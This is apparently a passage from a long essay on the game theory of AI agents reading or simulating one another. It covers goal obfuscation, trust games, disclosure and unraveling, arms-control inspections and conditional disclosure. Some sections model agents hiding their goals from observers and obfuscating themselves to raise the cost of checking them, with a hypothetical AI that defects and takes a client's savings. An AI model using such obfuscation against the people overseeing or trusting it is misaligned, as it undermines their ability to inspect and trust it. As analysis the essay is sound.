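The quantity I is the mutual information between action and goal, given the agent's position. Suppose an agent at a fork has two equally likely goals, one on each side. If it takes the road on its goal's side 90% of the time, its choice reveals 0.53 of the 1 bit needed to identify the goal. If it does so 60% of the time, its choice reveals only 0.03 bits. If it is equally likely to take a given road whichever goal it has, its choice reveals nothing, as with the attacker who tossed a coin although he knew where the stock was.

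In the first experiment, Alice knew which of two corners of a small grid held the reward, and Bob had to work it out by watching her. When she trained with a negative β, she moved straight up for as long as she could before turning towards the reward, which took no extra steps. Bob took about 30% longer to reach the goal than when she trained with a positive β, which led her to make her goal clear. When she trained without the β term, his time was between the two, but closer to the positive β case.

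In the second experiment, Alice had to take a longer route to hide her goal. She needed a key to one of two doors, and Bob had a shorter way to both. If she went directly to the key for her door, she revealed her goal, and Bob beat or tied her nearly every time. She could instead take the longer route to a master key that opened both doors. With a negative β, she learned to do this in about half of the training runs, and Bob then beat or tied her much less than half the time.

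Bob trained by watching Alice's finished policy, so the method worked against an observer who could learn. If I is zero, no observer can guess the goal from the actions better than by chance, even if he knows the whole policy. But the agent usually has to reveal something before it reaches the goal. And since I measures everything an ideal observer could infer, an agent may take a longer route to hide clues that its actual rival would have missed. Strouse and colleagues tested only small games. They cite a result by Tsitsiklis and Xu that, under certain assumptions, an agent can make its goal harder to predict only by taking longer to reach it.

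### What obfuscation costs in the trust game

The methods above protect an agent from rivals, but they can also stop a client from making the checks she needs before trusting it. In the 2023 example by Kovařík and colleagues, Alice could pay $7,000 to find out whether Bobble's AI would take her savings. Suppose Bobble can raise this cost, c (in thousands of dollars), by obfuscating the AI.

As before, the AI defects just often enough to leave Alice indifferent between simulating it and trusting it blindly, which now means with probability c/100. Her expected gain is then

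25(1 − c/100) − 100(c/100) = 25 − 1.25c

Two thirds of the 1.25c is her average simulation cost. The rest is her loss from defections by the AI, Bobble, which defects more often as the cost of detection rises. She simulates five times in six whatever the cost, so Bobble's expected payoff is still 25.

| Simulation cost | AI defects | Alice gains | Bobble gains | Alice simulates if she thinks the chance of defection is |
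|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0% | 25 | 25 | anything |
| **7** | 7% | 16.25 | 25 | 7% to 72% |
| **14** | 14% | 7.5 | 25 | 14% to 44% |
| **19** | 19% | 1.25 | 25 | 19% to 24% |
| **Above 20** | at least 20% | 0 | 0 | never |

When c reaches 20, Alice gains nothing from the deal. Above 20 she walks out, and Bobble's gain drops from 25 to 0. Obfuscation therefore seems harmless to Bobble until it destroys the deal. In the zero-sum game with the guard, by contrast, making her draws harder to read did not benefit the defender until the attacker's cost passed a threshold.

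Even a small benefit could lead Bobble to obfuscate a lot. If each $1,000 added to the simulation cost protected trade secrets worth $100, Bobble would want to raise c from 7 to just below 20. It would gain about $1,300, and Alice would lose nearly all of her $16,250.

This is risky if clients differ. Suppose their simulation costs are spread evenly between 5 and 15, and both sides know the cost in each deal. If Bobble doubles these costs, they range from 10 to 30 and half the clients walk out, so Bobble's average gain falls from 25 to 12.5. The last column of the table shows another risk. At a cost of 7, Alice is willing to investigate even if she is very suspicious, but at 19 she will do so only if her estimate falls within a narrow range.

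The limit is lower if Alice can learn only the AI's odds. In the loan example with partial trust, she then gains about 5.9 − 1.24c, so the deal fails once the cost exceeds about $4,800. If she could learn the AI's draw in the original version of that game, she would gain 20 − 1.2c, and the deal would hold up to a cost of about $16,700. An owner who gives his agent private randomness can therefore obfuscate it much less in other ways before the deal fails.

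### Costs to the owner and to honest customers

Measures against copying also affect people who aren't copying anything. The Tribune reports that Anthropic turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* gives the company's false-positive rate as less than 0.1%, which could mean up to 1,000 blocked requests per million legitimate ones. According to KultureGeek, some customers also had to adapt their software.

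The three US agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers so that the answers are less useful for training. A customer wrongly suspected of copying would get worse answers without knowing why. The agencies also report that copiers check the data they collect for such countermeasures, so the alterations may fool honest customers more easily than copiers.

An owner can also lose the ability to check her own agent. She can avoid this by keeping a readable original and giving others only the scrambled version. But if she buys the agent from a vendor who hides how it works, she is in Alice's position and can't inspect it for flaws like the ring in Go, which a rival may find by playing against it. If the provider restricts access to the model's reasoning, she may be unable to find out why her agent gave away $2,000 in a negotiation.

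Finally, obfuscation that clients can see may make them suspicious. Suppose 10% of AI firms plan to cheat and all of them obfuscate their agents, while 20% of honest firms obfuscate theirs to protect trade secrets. When Alice meets an obfuscated agent, the chance that it will cheat her is 0.10/(0.10 + 0.18), or about 36%. In the Bobble game, she would gain on average by blindly trusting an agent with a 10% chance of defecting, but not one with a 36% chance. If simulating the agent costs more than about $16,000, she walks out, and if the firm is honest, it loses the $25,000 it would have earned. If honest firms obfuscated as often as dishonest ones, obfuscation would give her no reason for extra suspicion.

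## When mutual transparency benefits both sides and which agents refuse it

An honest firm that hides how its agent works can lose a deal that would have benefited both it and the client. Two agents that could read each other would avoid this, but each would have to reveal how it works to learn how the other does. Whether they agree to that depends partly on when they decide.

### Before and after an agent knows its value

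In the sealed-price game with uniform values, a buyer and a seller each gain 0.070 on average when they shade their offers as in the straight-line equilibrium. They each gain 0.083 on average if they can see both the buyer's true value v and the seller's true cost c, and are bound to trade at the midpoint of the two whenever v exceeds c.

This change is an *ex ante* Pareto improvement because both sides expect to gain before they learn their own types. An *interim* Pareto improvement must leave no type worse off once each side knows its own type but not the other's. In *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, Holmstrom and Myerson (1983) compared six concepts of efficiency, which differ in when people judge their welfare and whether the rule must account for their incentives to lie. Reading removes the chance to lie, but whether the change counts as an improvement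 still depends on when the two sides judge it.

With both numbers open, a buyer with value v gains (v − c)/2 from every seller whose cost is below v. Averaged over all sellers, that is

∫₀ᵛ (v − c)/2 dc = v²/4

When both numbers are hidden, the buyer trades only if c is at most v − 1/4. The straight-line offers give a price of (v + c)/3 + 1/6, so he gains 2v/3 − c/3 − 1/6 from each trade. Averaged over all sellers, his gain is (v − 1/4)²/2.

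| Buyer's value | Expected gain, numbers hidden | Expected gain, numbers open |
|---|---|---|
| **0.25** | 0 | 0.016 |
| **0.50** | 0.031 | 0.063 |
| **0.75** | 0.125 | 0.141 |
| **1.00** | 0.281 | 0.250 |

A buyer gains equally from transparency and secrecy when v² = 2(v − 1/4)², which gives v = (2 + √2)/4, or about 0.854. Buyers with higher values prefer secrecy and, by symmetry, so do sellers with costs below 0.146. At least one side prefers secrecy in 27% of pairings, so a move to transparency is not an interim Pareto improvement.

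A buyer with a value of 1 shows why. He pays 1/2 + c/3 when his value and the seller's cost, c, are hidden, and 1/2 + c/2 when both are open. Openness also lets him trade with sellers whose costs are above 0.75, but on average he gains only 0.016 from those deals and loses 0.047 on the deals he would have made anyway.

Sometimes both sides want to go back to secrecy. A buyer with a value of 0.9 and a seller with a cost of 0.1 would trade at 0.50 under either arrangement, but each expects to gain from secrecy because each assumes the other is average. Holmstrom and Myerson give an example in which everyone may reject a rule even though it is efficient given the incentive to lie. They call a rule durable if it can resist such a rejection, and they prove that some efficient rules are durable.

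An owner whose agent will make a thousand purchases is close to the ex ante position and should be willing to agree to transparency for all of them at once, but an owner who urgently needs one licence already knows her type and may refuse. *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules* (Crawford, 1985) studies how far contracts can achieve efficiency, paying particular attention to whether people commit to a procedure before or after they learn their private information. For AI agents, this suggests settling the terms of transparency before anyone briefs an agent on a particular deal.

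### Why refusing may not preserve the secret

Buyers with values above 0.854 would prefer the old equilibrium, but if they refuse to be transparent, the seller can infer that their values are high. Suppose her cost is 0.2. She would normally ask 0.38, but every buyer above 0.854 bids at least 0.65 in the old equilibrium, so when a buyer refuses, she can raise her ask to 0.65 without losing the sale. A buyer with a value of 0.9 would then pay about 0.67, compared with 0.55 if he had been transparent.

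In the licence example, the seller couldn't read buyers' values, which were spread evenly from $0 to $1,000. She charged $500 and earned an average of $250, while buyers gained an average of $125. Suppose she offers $200 to any buyer who lets her read his value, and then charges him exactly that value.

Buyers with values above $700 refuse at first, because they gain more than $200 by paying the usual $500. The seller works out that only they refuse, so she raises the price for refusers to $700. Now a buyer needs a value above $900 to gain more than $200 by refusing. When the seller raises the price again, to $900, every buyer accepts, because even the buyer with the highest value would gain only $100 by refusing.

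This process is called *unraveling*. On average, the seller now earns $300 and buyers gain $200, so both sides are better off in expectation. But a buyer with a value of $900 gains only $200, down from $400 before the offer. He accepts only because secrecy became worthless to him once other buyers accepted. An agent's choice to be transparent is therefore weak evidence that it is better off than it would be if transparency were impossible.

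Grossman and Milgrom each published the general argument in 1981, about sellers who can prove the quality of their goods. Titova and Zhang restate its conditions in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025). The informed side must always want the other side to take a higher action, such as buying a larger quantity, and the other side must be able to adjust that action finely. The seller with the best goods then proves their quality, the seller with the next best does the same to avoid being mistaken for those with worse goods, and so on down.

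### When silence stays safe

Suppose AI agents' reliabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each agent can prove its own, and a client pays each in proportion to the reliability she expects. If an agent with a reliability of 0.9 stayed silent, she would pay it according to the average reliability of silent agents, so it proves its reliability.

If the client only decides whether to hire an agent, the argument fails. Say she hires when she expects a reliability of at least 2/3. Every agent above 1/3 can prove only that its reliability is at least 1/3. The average in this group is exactly 2/3, so she hires them all. The 0.9 agent has no reason to prove more, because it already has the job. She hires two thirds of agents instead of one third, and gains nothing from hiring them.

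Titova and Zhang identify which outcomes are possible when the receiver has a limited number of actions. The informed side must do at least as well as it would by revealing everything, and each action must be the receiver's best choice given what she can infer. These two conditions are also sufficient if the outcome assigns a single action to each type. Full disclosure remains an equilibrium, because a client who assumes the worst about anything an agent leaves out would treat "at least 1/3" as exactly 1/3, and the better agents would then prove more.

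In the hiring example, the agents would do no better by committing to a disclosure policy before learning their own reliability. Titova and Zhang prove that this holds whenever the receiver has two actions and the types form a continuous range. With only a few types, commitment can help much more. In a well-known example, 30% of defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A prosecutor who could commit to a noisy test would get 60% of defendants convicted, compared with 30% for a prosecutor who learns the truth first and can make only true statements.

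DiGiovanni and Clifton list other reasons why unraveling fails, including the cost of disclosure, which Grossman and Hart studied in 1980 and Jovanovic in 1982. If the client in the earlier example, who pays in proportion to reliability, pays $1,000 for perfect reliability and an audit costs an agent $100, agents below 0.2 stay silent. A silent agent earns $100, the average for that group. An agent at exactly 0.2 would also net $100 if it paid for the audit, because the client would pay it $200.

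Disclosure also fails when the client can't tell whether an agent is able to disclose, as Dye showed in 1985 and Shin in 1994. If half of all agents can't prove their reliability, those that can but whose reliability is below 0.41 will withhold the proof, because the client can't distinguish them from agents that have none. If only one agent in ten lacks proof, those below 0.24 still withhold it. Most agents currently run on models that outsiders can't inspect, so a vendor can plausibly say it has no proof to offer, and a client can't conclude much from its silence.

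Finally, an agent may stay closed because the evidence of its strength also exposes a weakness. DiGiovanni and Clifton adapt an example about two countries that dispute a territory. To add numbers, suppose the territory is worth 100 and a war costs each country 10. The second country wins with probability 0.8 if its army is strong and 0.4 if it is weak. The first country thinks the second is probably weak and offers it 30. A weak country accepts this offer, but a strong one rejects it because it expects 70 from fighting.

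Inspectors could confirm that the second country's army is strong, and the first country would then offer 70. But they would also learn which of two places the second country has left undefended. A raid there would take 15 of the 70, leaving the second country with 55, so a strong country refuses the inspection and fights. Similarly, a seller's agent could reveal its code to prove that it will walk away from a low offer, but the buyer might find an odd phrase that makes the agent give in.

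### When both sides want reading to be expensive

In all these cases, at least one side would like to read the other. But in an example from the 2023 paper by Kovařík and colleagues, neither side wants reading to be easy, even the side that would do it.

Alice proposes a startup to Bob. If he joins, the business succeeds and each gets 100. Bob then puts his profit in an account with a four-letter password, and Alice can leave it alone or make one guess. If she guesses correctly, she ends up with 200 and he with −10. If she is wrong, she goes to jail, which costs her 999, and he gets 123. There are 456,976 possible passwords, so without simulation she doesn't guess, and both get 100.

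Now suppose she can easily simulate Bob and learn what he will choose, including the password. She would steal his money. He expects this and doesn't join, so both lose the 100 they would have had. She would gladly give up the ability, but he wouldn't believe a promise not to use it, because once he has joined she gains 100 by breaking it.

Theft remains profitable until the simulation cost reaches 100. At a cost of 20, Alice and Bob may still cooperate occasionally. In one equilibrium, Bob joins one time in five and Alice simulates him ten times in eleven. He gains nothing on average and she gains 20.

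The problem disappears if Alice can read only Bob's policy and odds. She learns that he picks each password with equal probability, so if she guesses, she will still almost certainly go to jail. Bob can therefore let her read his whole policy as long as he draws the password afterwards.

In their 2024 paper, Kovařík and colleagues add a password to the loan game in which Alice can trust a robot fully, partially or not at all. If Alice can read the result of the robot's random draw, Bob stays out, and both do worse than if she couldn't read the robot at all. If she can read only the odds of each result, there is an equilibrium in which both do better than if she couldn't read the robot. An owner who opens her agent's code to clients should therefore keep account keys and passwords out of it, and have the agent generate any new ones after the inspection.

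The 2023 paper describes a game that is unfair to the reader if she never reads and unfair to the other player if she always does. Either can refuse to play, so both benefit only when reading takes enough resources that she doesn't always do it, but not so many that she never does.

### When the answer depends on what would happen otherwise

The two delivery robots at the narrow bridge are playing a game that economists call Chicken. Suppose a robot gets 3 if it crosses while the other waits, 1 if it waits while the other crosses, 0 if both wait, and −6 if they crash.

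In the equilibrium where both robots choose at random, each crosses with probability 0.3, they crash 9% of the time, and each gets an average payoff of 0.3. If one robot is paid to read the other, the only remaining equilibrium is the one where the robot being read crosses first. How much each robot gains depends on which equilibrium they would otherwise have played.

| Without reading, they would have | Change for the reader | Change for the robot being read |
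|---|---|---|
| **Crossed at random** | +0.7 | +2.7 |
| **Let the reader cross first** | −2 | +2 |
| **Let the other robot cross first** | 0 | 0 |

A reader who thought all three equally likely would expect to lose 0.43 and should refuse to read. If she were sure that they would otherwise cross at random, she should agree to it. Even when both sides know every payoff, they can disagree about whether reading would help them because they expect different outcomes without it.

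One agent reading another is less controversial when both prefer the same outcome. Suppose two agents must choose the same file format, and one format is better for both. They could get stuck on the worse one, each using it because the other does. Paying one agent to read the other removes this equilibrium, because the agent being read can pick the better format and count on the reader to follow.

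If the reader pays to learn only the probability that the other agent will choose each option, the bad equilibria remain, as in the trust games. The 2024 paper shows that reading then adds equilibria in which both agents do better than by choosing at random, but the reader always gets less than she would if they both settled on her favourite option.

### Who gains and who refuses

The table assumes that reading another agent costs little, or that somebody pays for it, and that the agents reach an equilibrium in which they do read. In the last row, each side reads the other.

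| Kind of game | Reader | Agent being read | Who refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Zero-sum, reader learns the draw** | gains | loses | the agent being read |
| **Zero-sum, reader learns optimal odds** | no change | no change | nobody |
| **Trust, reader learns the draw** | gains | gains | nobody |
| **Trust, reader learns only the odds** | gains only if partial trust is possible | gains only if partial trust is possible | nobody |
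| **Commitment** | loses | gains | the reader |
| **Password, reader learns the draw** | loses | loses | both |
| **Password, reader learns only the odds** | no change | no change | nobody |
| **Coordination with one best outcome** | gains or no change | gains or no change | nobody |
| **Chicken** | gains, loses or no change | gains or no change | a reader who expects to go first |
| **Seller names the price and reads the buyer's value** | gains | loses | the buyer |
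| **Sealed prices, both sides open, midpoint rule** | gains on average | gains on average | buyers above 0.854 and sellers below 0.146 |

Real deals often combine situations from several rows. The buyer in the car sale would benefit from checking that the seller's agent describes the car honestly, which is a matter of trust. But that check might also reveal the lowest price the seller will accept, which would put her in the same position as the buyer in the second-to-last row.

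### Why there is no general test

The 2023 paper proves that deciding from a game's payoffs whether reading would help is co-NP-hard when the reader learns the draw. The 2024 paper proves that it is NP-hard when she learns only the odds. Roughly, this means that every known method needs an enormous amount of computation on some large games, and most computer scientists believe that no method can avoid this.

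The 2023 result concerns whether reading adds an equilibrium in which both players do at least as well as in every equilibrium without it. The 2024 result covers several versions of this question, including whether reading adds an equilibrium that is better than all the old ones for both players, for either one, or for the sum of their payoffs.

Deciding whether reading helps is hard largely because it requires working out what would happen without reading. The proof in the 2024 paper joins two games. In one, reading is certain to produce a good outcome. The other may already have an equilibrium that is just as good, but finding out whether it does is known to be NP-hard. Reading helps only if that equilibrium doesn't exist, so anyone who could decide whether reading helps could also solve the NP-hard problem.

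As the cost of reading rises, the equilibria change abruptly at certain values of that cost. A game where each player has n actions can have 2ⁿ or more such values, which is over a million when each player has 20 actions.

In many games, the equilibria are easier to find. If no two payoffs are equal and reading the draw lowers the reader's payoff by a small enough amount, the time needed to find all the equilibria grows only in proportion to the size of the payoff table. In each equilibrium, every player uses a single action or mixes between two. The equilibria of the same game without reading may still be hard to find. Games with several stages also often fail the first condition, because some of their payoffs are equal. If Bob doesn't join the startup, for example, every password gives the same payoffs. In practice, an owner will usually have to recognise what kind of game her agent is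 in.

### Inspectors who learn too much

Governments face a similar problem when they negotiate limits on weapons. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states keep arming when an agreement would save both sides money. The usual answer, that each side fears the other would cheat in secret, is incomplete because it doesn't explain why states don't let in enough inspectors to prove they aren't cheating.

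One explanation for why states refuse arms inspections is that inspectors who can detect forbidden weapons also learn how to attack the country they inspect. For an agreement to work, the inspected state must therefore be open enough to deter cheating, but not so open that the inspecting state would rather use what it has learned than keep the agreement.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how deterring cheating can conflict with preventing an attack. Suppose a state that cheats gains 10 if inspectors miss it and loses 20 if they catch it. To deter cheating, inspectors must catch it with probability at least 1/3. Suppose also that when inspections detect cheating with probability t, the other side gains 30t − 15 by attacking rather than keeping the agreement. It attacks if t is above 1/2, so any level between 1/3 and 1/2 works. If the inspected sites hold more secrets and the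 gain from attacking is 60t − 15, the limit drops to 1/4. That is below the 1/3 needed to deter cheating, so no agreement is possible.

Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections revealed nothing militarily useful, some level of openness would always support an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. The basic obstacle in their model is therefore that the inspecting state can't commit to not exploiting what it sees, rather than secrecy about weapons. The inspecting state is like the seller who learns the most a buyer would pay and is free to charge that full amount.

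The paper supports the theory with three sets of cases. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow its government. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it couldn't otherwise be sure of Germany. The most successful agreement of that period limited only large warships, which each side could count by ordinary spying. During the Cold War, most agreements likewise covered weapons that each superpower could monitor by itself.

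The arms races in these cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure doesn't measure how much spending an agreement would have prevented, and Coe and Vaynman chose the cases. Still, the theory explains both why there were so few agreements and which weapons they covered, while distrust alone wouldn't explain both.

*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that small satellites and AI can make both monitoring and espionage more effective, so better technology may not make it easier for states to agree. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applies this to a possible agreement between the United States and China to declare large AI training runs in advance. To check the declarations, monitors might want to know how many chips a data centre has, how they are connected and how heavily they are used. The same information could also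 reveal how fast the country can mobilise computing power and how its leading laboratories work.

Daley describes a vicious circle. Each side fears spying, so it restricts the data it provides. The other side is then less certain of its compliance and demands more access, which increases the fear of spying. In 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

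He also warns that the comparison with nuclear weapons has limits. Some arms agreements depended partly on each side accepting that it was vulnerable to the other. If a lead in AI could become permanent, the leader would have no reason to give warning of its progress, regardless of what inspectors could see.

The same two requirements apply to AI agents that bargain or trade whenever inspecting an agent reveals both whether it is honest and where it is weak. They may be harder to meet than in arms control, because an inspector sees one site for a few days, while a rival with a copy of an agent can test it without limit. An owner can protect her secrets by replacing her agent after an inspection, which is easier than it is for a state to move its bases, but the inspection is then no longer evidence about the agent in use. The states Coe and Vaynman describe also deter cheating by threatening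 to end an agreement that both sides value over many years. Two agents that meet only once would need a contract or a court instead.

### States that keep each other guessing

Coe and Vaynman explain why states refuse inspections, but Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, explain why states are uncertain about each other's strength in the first place. In their models, two states start with no private information, choose how much to invest in their armies, and then bargain. Each has an incentive to keep the other uncertain about its exact strength, even though this creates a risk of war.

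For example, suppose two states are dividing something worth 10. The first can secretly build up its army at a cost of 1, and the second then makes a single offer. If they fight after the first has armed, each gets 4. If they fight and the first hasn't armed, it gets 1 and the second gets 7.

If the second state were sure that the first had armed, it would offer 4. The first could then save the cost of arming and still get 4. If the second were sure that the first hadn't armed, it would offer 1, and the first would do better to arm and fight. So neither can be certain what the other will do. In equilibrium, the first state arms 60% of the time, and the second offers 4 with probability two thirds. They go to war whenever the first state has armed and the second offers 1, which happens in 20% of cases.

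A seller who can look for a second buyer before she negotiates is in much the same position. If the first buyer were sure she had one, she could skip the search. The result applies less well if the first buyer can read her agent's briefing, because he would see whether the second buyer existed. She would always search, and he would always make the higher offer.

With the numbers above, reading would end the wars but leave both sides no better off. The first state averages 3 and the second 6 whether or not the army is visible. When it is visible, the first state arms every time, which cancels out what both sides save by not fighting, so neither would fund an inspection.

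## Revealing only part of the information, or revealing it on conditions

So far an agent has mostly had to show everything or nothing. It can also prove that a number lies within a certain range without showing the number, or reveal a secret only to a counterpart that is bound to use it in an agreed way.

### Proving a range instead of a number

In the earlier software licence example, the buyer's value is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the seller charges 1/2 if she learns nothing about it.

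Ali, Lewis and Vasserman (2019), in *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing*, first suppose that the buyer can either prove his exact value or stay silent. This never helps him. If he proves his value, the seller charges exactly that amount, so every buyer whose value is above the price for silent buyers stays silent. That price can't be below 1/2. If it were 0.4, everyone above 0.4 would be silent, and the seller would earn 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. She could earn 0.25 from the same group by charging 1/2. (Buyers did gain on average in the earlier example where the seller offered $200 to read their values, but there she paid them for it.)

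The buyer does better if he can prove that his value lies within a range. In one equilibrium, he proves whether it is between 1/2 and 1, between 1/4 and 1/2, between 1/8 and 1/4, and so on, and the seller charges the bottom of that range. A buyer with a value of 0.3 proves that it is between 1/4 and 1/2, and pays 0.25. The seller has no reason to charge more, because a price of 0.30 would lose a fifth of the sales in that range and earn her 0.24 on average.

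Every buyer now gets the licence, at an average price of

1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 + 1/8 × 1/8 + … = 1/3

The seller therefore earns 1/3. The licence is worth 1/2 on average, so the buyer gains 1/6.

| | Value hidden | Range proved | Value open |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gain of a buyer with value 0.30** | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| **Gain of a buyer with value 0.45** | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| **Gain of a buyer with value 0.90** | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
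| **Average over all buyers** | 1/8 | 1/6 | 0 |
| **Seller's average** | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Buyers with values up to 1/2 are better off, and those with higher values pay the same as before. Nobody is worse off, even after learning his own value, so this is an interim Pareto improvement, unlike the midpoint rule for sealed prices.

Unraveling doesn't occur here, because the lowest buyers in each range gain nothing by proving more to set themselves apart. A buyer with a value of 0.55 already pays only 0.50, and he would pay 0.55 if he proved his exact value. Proving an unusual range doesn't help him either. If he proves that his value is between 0.4 and 0.7, the seller assumes it is 0.7, the worst case for the buyer, and charges that.

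How much buyers gain depends heavily on the width of the ranges. If the bottom of each range is a fraction λ of its top and the seller charges the bottom, the average price is λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 0.9, that is 0.47, which leaves buyers with almost no gain. With λ below 1/2, the seller would charge more than the bottom of the range and some buyers would drop out. Ali and his co-authors show that buyers can gain at most 1/6 on average in any equilibrium of this example.

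The method also works for other distributions of values. The top range contains all buyers whose values are above the seller's usual price. The next contains those whose values are above the price she would charge if she sold only to the remaining buyers, and so on.

However, the good equilibrium is one of many. In another, the seller assumes that any buyer who doesn't fully prove his value has the highest possible one, so every buyer reveals his exact value and she takes the whole surplus. Buyers therefore need a way to settle on the same ranges, which Ali and colleagues suggest an intermediary or platform could provide. A vendor of buying agents could do this by building the ranges into every agent it sells.

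*From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies a broader class of deals, in which one side privately knows its type and the other would take all the surplus if it learned that type. Under standard conditions, the informed side can do almost as well by disclosing evidence itself as it could with an outside designer who decided what the other side learns. But in some equilibria it does worse than if it had no evidence to show.

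### Showing different things to different sellers

When sellers compete, even all-or-nothing proof can help the buyer. In another example from Ali and colleagues, there is a seller at each end of a 2 km road, and travelling costs the buyer 1 per km. If neither seller knows where the buyer is, both charge 2. A buyer 0.2 km from the right-hand seller then spends 2.2 in total.

Suppose he instead proves his location only to the left-hand seller. She cuts her price to 0 because she knows she has to compensate him for a long trip. The right-hand seller infers from his silence that he is within half a kilometre of her, but doesn't know where. She charges 1, and he spends 1.2. Buyers nearer the middle do best by proving their location to both sellers. A buyer 0.8 km from the right-hand seller then also spends 1.2, down from 2.8.

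A buyer's agent would thus want to prove its flexibility to the seller it is less likely to choose and withhold that proof from its favourite. This works only if the two sellers don't share what they learn.

### Proving strength without exposing a weakness

Revealing only a range doesn't help if the evidence can't be shared in part. Country 2 had this problem in the earlier example when its army was strong, because the inspectors who could confirm its strength would also find the place it had left undefended. The territory was worth 100, a war reduced each side's payoff by 10, and country 2 won with probability 0.8 if strong and 0.4 if weak. The example now also assumes that country 1 thinks country 2 is strong with probability 0.3.

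DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, give the condition under which country 1 gambles on a low offer. It does so if the probability that country 2 is strong is below

(p_S − p_W) / (p_S − p_W + c₁ + c₂)

where p_S and p_W are the strong and weak types' chances of winning, and c₁ and c₂ are the costs of war as shares of the territory's value. Here the limit is 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, so country 1 offers 30. It keeps 70 if country 2 is weak and gets 10 from the war if country 2 is strong, which averages 52. An offer of 70 would always bring peace but leave country 1 only 30.

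With *conditional disclosure*, country 2 reveals its private information only to a counterpart that is bound to disclose and act in an agreed way. Country 1 has nothing to disclose in this example, so it only has to bind itself not to raid the weak spot, and to offer 80 if the inspectors find a strong army and 30 if they find a weak one.

| | Country 1, on average | Strong country 2 | Weak country 2 |
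|---|---|---|---|
| **No inspection** | 52 | 70 (after a war) | 30 |
| **Inspection without conditions** | – | refuses, as it would get 55 | – |
| **Inspection on the agreed conditions** | 55 | 80 | 30 |
| **Inspectors can see only the army** | 58 | 70 | 30 |

Avoiding a war saves the two sides a combined 20. They would have fought 30% of the time, so the agreement saves them 6 on average, which it splits equally.

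In the last row, disclosure needs no conditions. A strong country 2 can prove its strength safely, so country 1 treats a refusal as a sign of weakness, and ordinary unraveling leads to disclosure. An owner should therefore first look for a way to separate what she wants to prove from what she needs to hide. DiGiovanni and Clifton note that this may be impossible for an agent whose neural network has no cleanly separated parts, and conditional disclosure is meant for such cases.

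### What conditional disclosure can achieve

The general model in DiGiovanni and Clifton's 2023 paper has any number of players. Each player learns its own type and then submits a *device*, a binding rule that takes the other players' devices as input. The rule determines which other players see the player's type and which action the player takes.

Their main result is a folk theorem, the name economists give to results that a very wide range of outcomes can be an equilibrium. A set of payoffs can arise in equilibrium if and only if it meets two conditions:

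- Some joint policy produces it. The policy may depend on everybody's true type and on a random signal that all players trust.
- Each player gets at least as much as it could against the harshest punishment that the others can impose without knowing its type or showing it theirs.

For player j with type t_j, the second condition is

x_j(t_j) ≥ max over a_j of E[u_j(t, a_j, τ)]

where x_j is the agreed payoff, a_j is any action j might take instead, τ is the others' punishment policy, and the average is over the others' types. The same τ has to work for every type that j could have.

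Françoise Forges proved a similar theorem in 2013 for devices that can't disclose types. Her version also requires that honest reporting be worthwhile, a third condition that verifiable disclosure makes unnecessary.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that everyone will be better off than before. Buyers with values above 0.854 preferred sealed prices to the midpoint rule. But they accept the midpoint rule if the seller's device won't trade with buyers who don't disclose, because refusing would leave them with nothing.

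In another of DiGiovanni and Clifton's examples, every type of firm gains from conditional disclosure. Two firms bid for a prize, the higher bid wins, and both pay what they bid. Each firm's value s for the prize is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Without conditional disclosure, neither firm reveals its value in equilibrium, and each bids s²/2. A firm wins with probability s, so its expected gain is s² − s²/2 = s²/2. With conditional disclosure, the firm with the lower value can bid nothing and the other a token amount, which raises each firm's expected gain to nearly s². For a firm with a value of 0.8, the expected gain doubles from 0.32 to almost 0.64. If the bids are advertising or lobbying costs, this saves real resources. But if an auctioneer collects the bids, conditional disclosure gives the firms a reliable way to collude, and she loses an average of 1/3.

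Players who punish a deviator must keep their own types secret from it, because the deviator could otherwise adapt. Suppose country 1 won't accept the agreed conditions, so country 2 rejects every offer and they go to war, which gives country 1 an average payoff of 38. If country 2 had revealed its weak spot, country 1 could also carry out a successful raid. A raid worth 15 would raise its average to 53, and no agreement that gave it less than 53 would hold. With more than two players, the punishers may still have to reveal their types to one another to coordinate.

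### How two agents can each wait for the other

If each agent discloses only after the other has, both may wait forever. The devices in the theorem avoid this by checking the other devices' identity instead of their behavior, which makes them as brittle as Tennenholtz's program.

Caspar Oesterheld found a sturdier solution for the Prisoner's Dilemma in 2019:

```
With probability ε: cooperate
Otherwise: do what the other program does against this one
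```

To carry out the second line, the program simulates its opponent, which may in turn simulate the program, and so on. If two copies meet and ε is 5%, this chain ends after 19 simulations on average. The last program in the chain cooperates without running a simulation, so the one before it cooperates too, and so on back to the first. A program that always defects gets cooperation only 5% of the time. With the payoffs from the car sale, it averages 1.1 instead of the 2 it would get by cooperating.

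Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that simulation-based programs treat any two opponents the same way if they behave the same way. These programs only need to run their opponent, without proving anything about it, so the opponent can be a large neural network that nobody understands.

The method fails with three players because each program simulates two others, each of those simulates two more, and the number of simulations can grow without end. Simulating one opponent chosen at random doesn't always help. Suppose players 2 and 3 can each cooperate or defect, and player 1 is supposed to punish whoever defects first. If player 1 simulates player 2 and sees a defection, it can't tell whether player 2 defected first or was punishing player 3.

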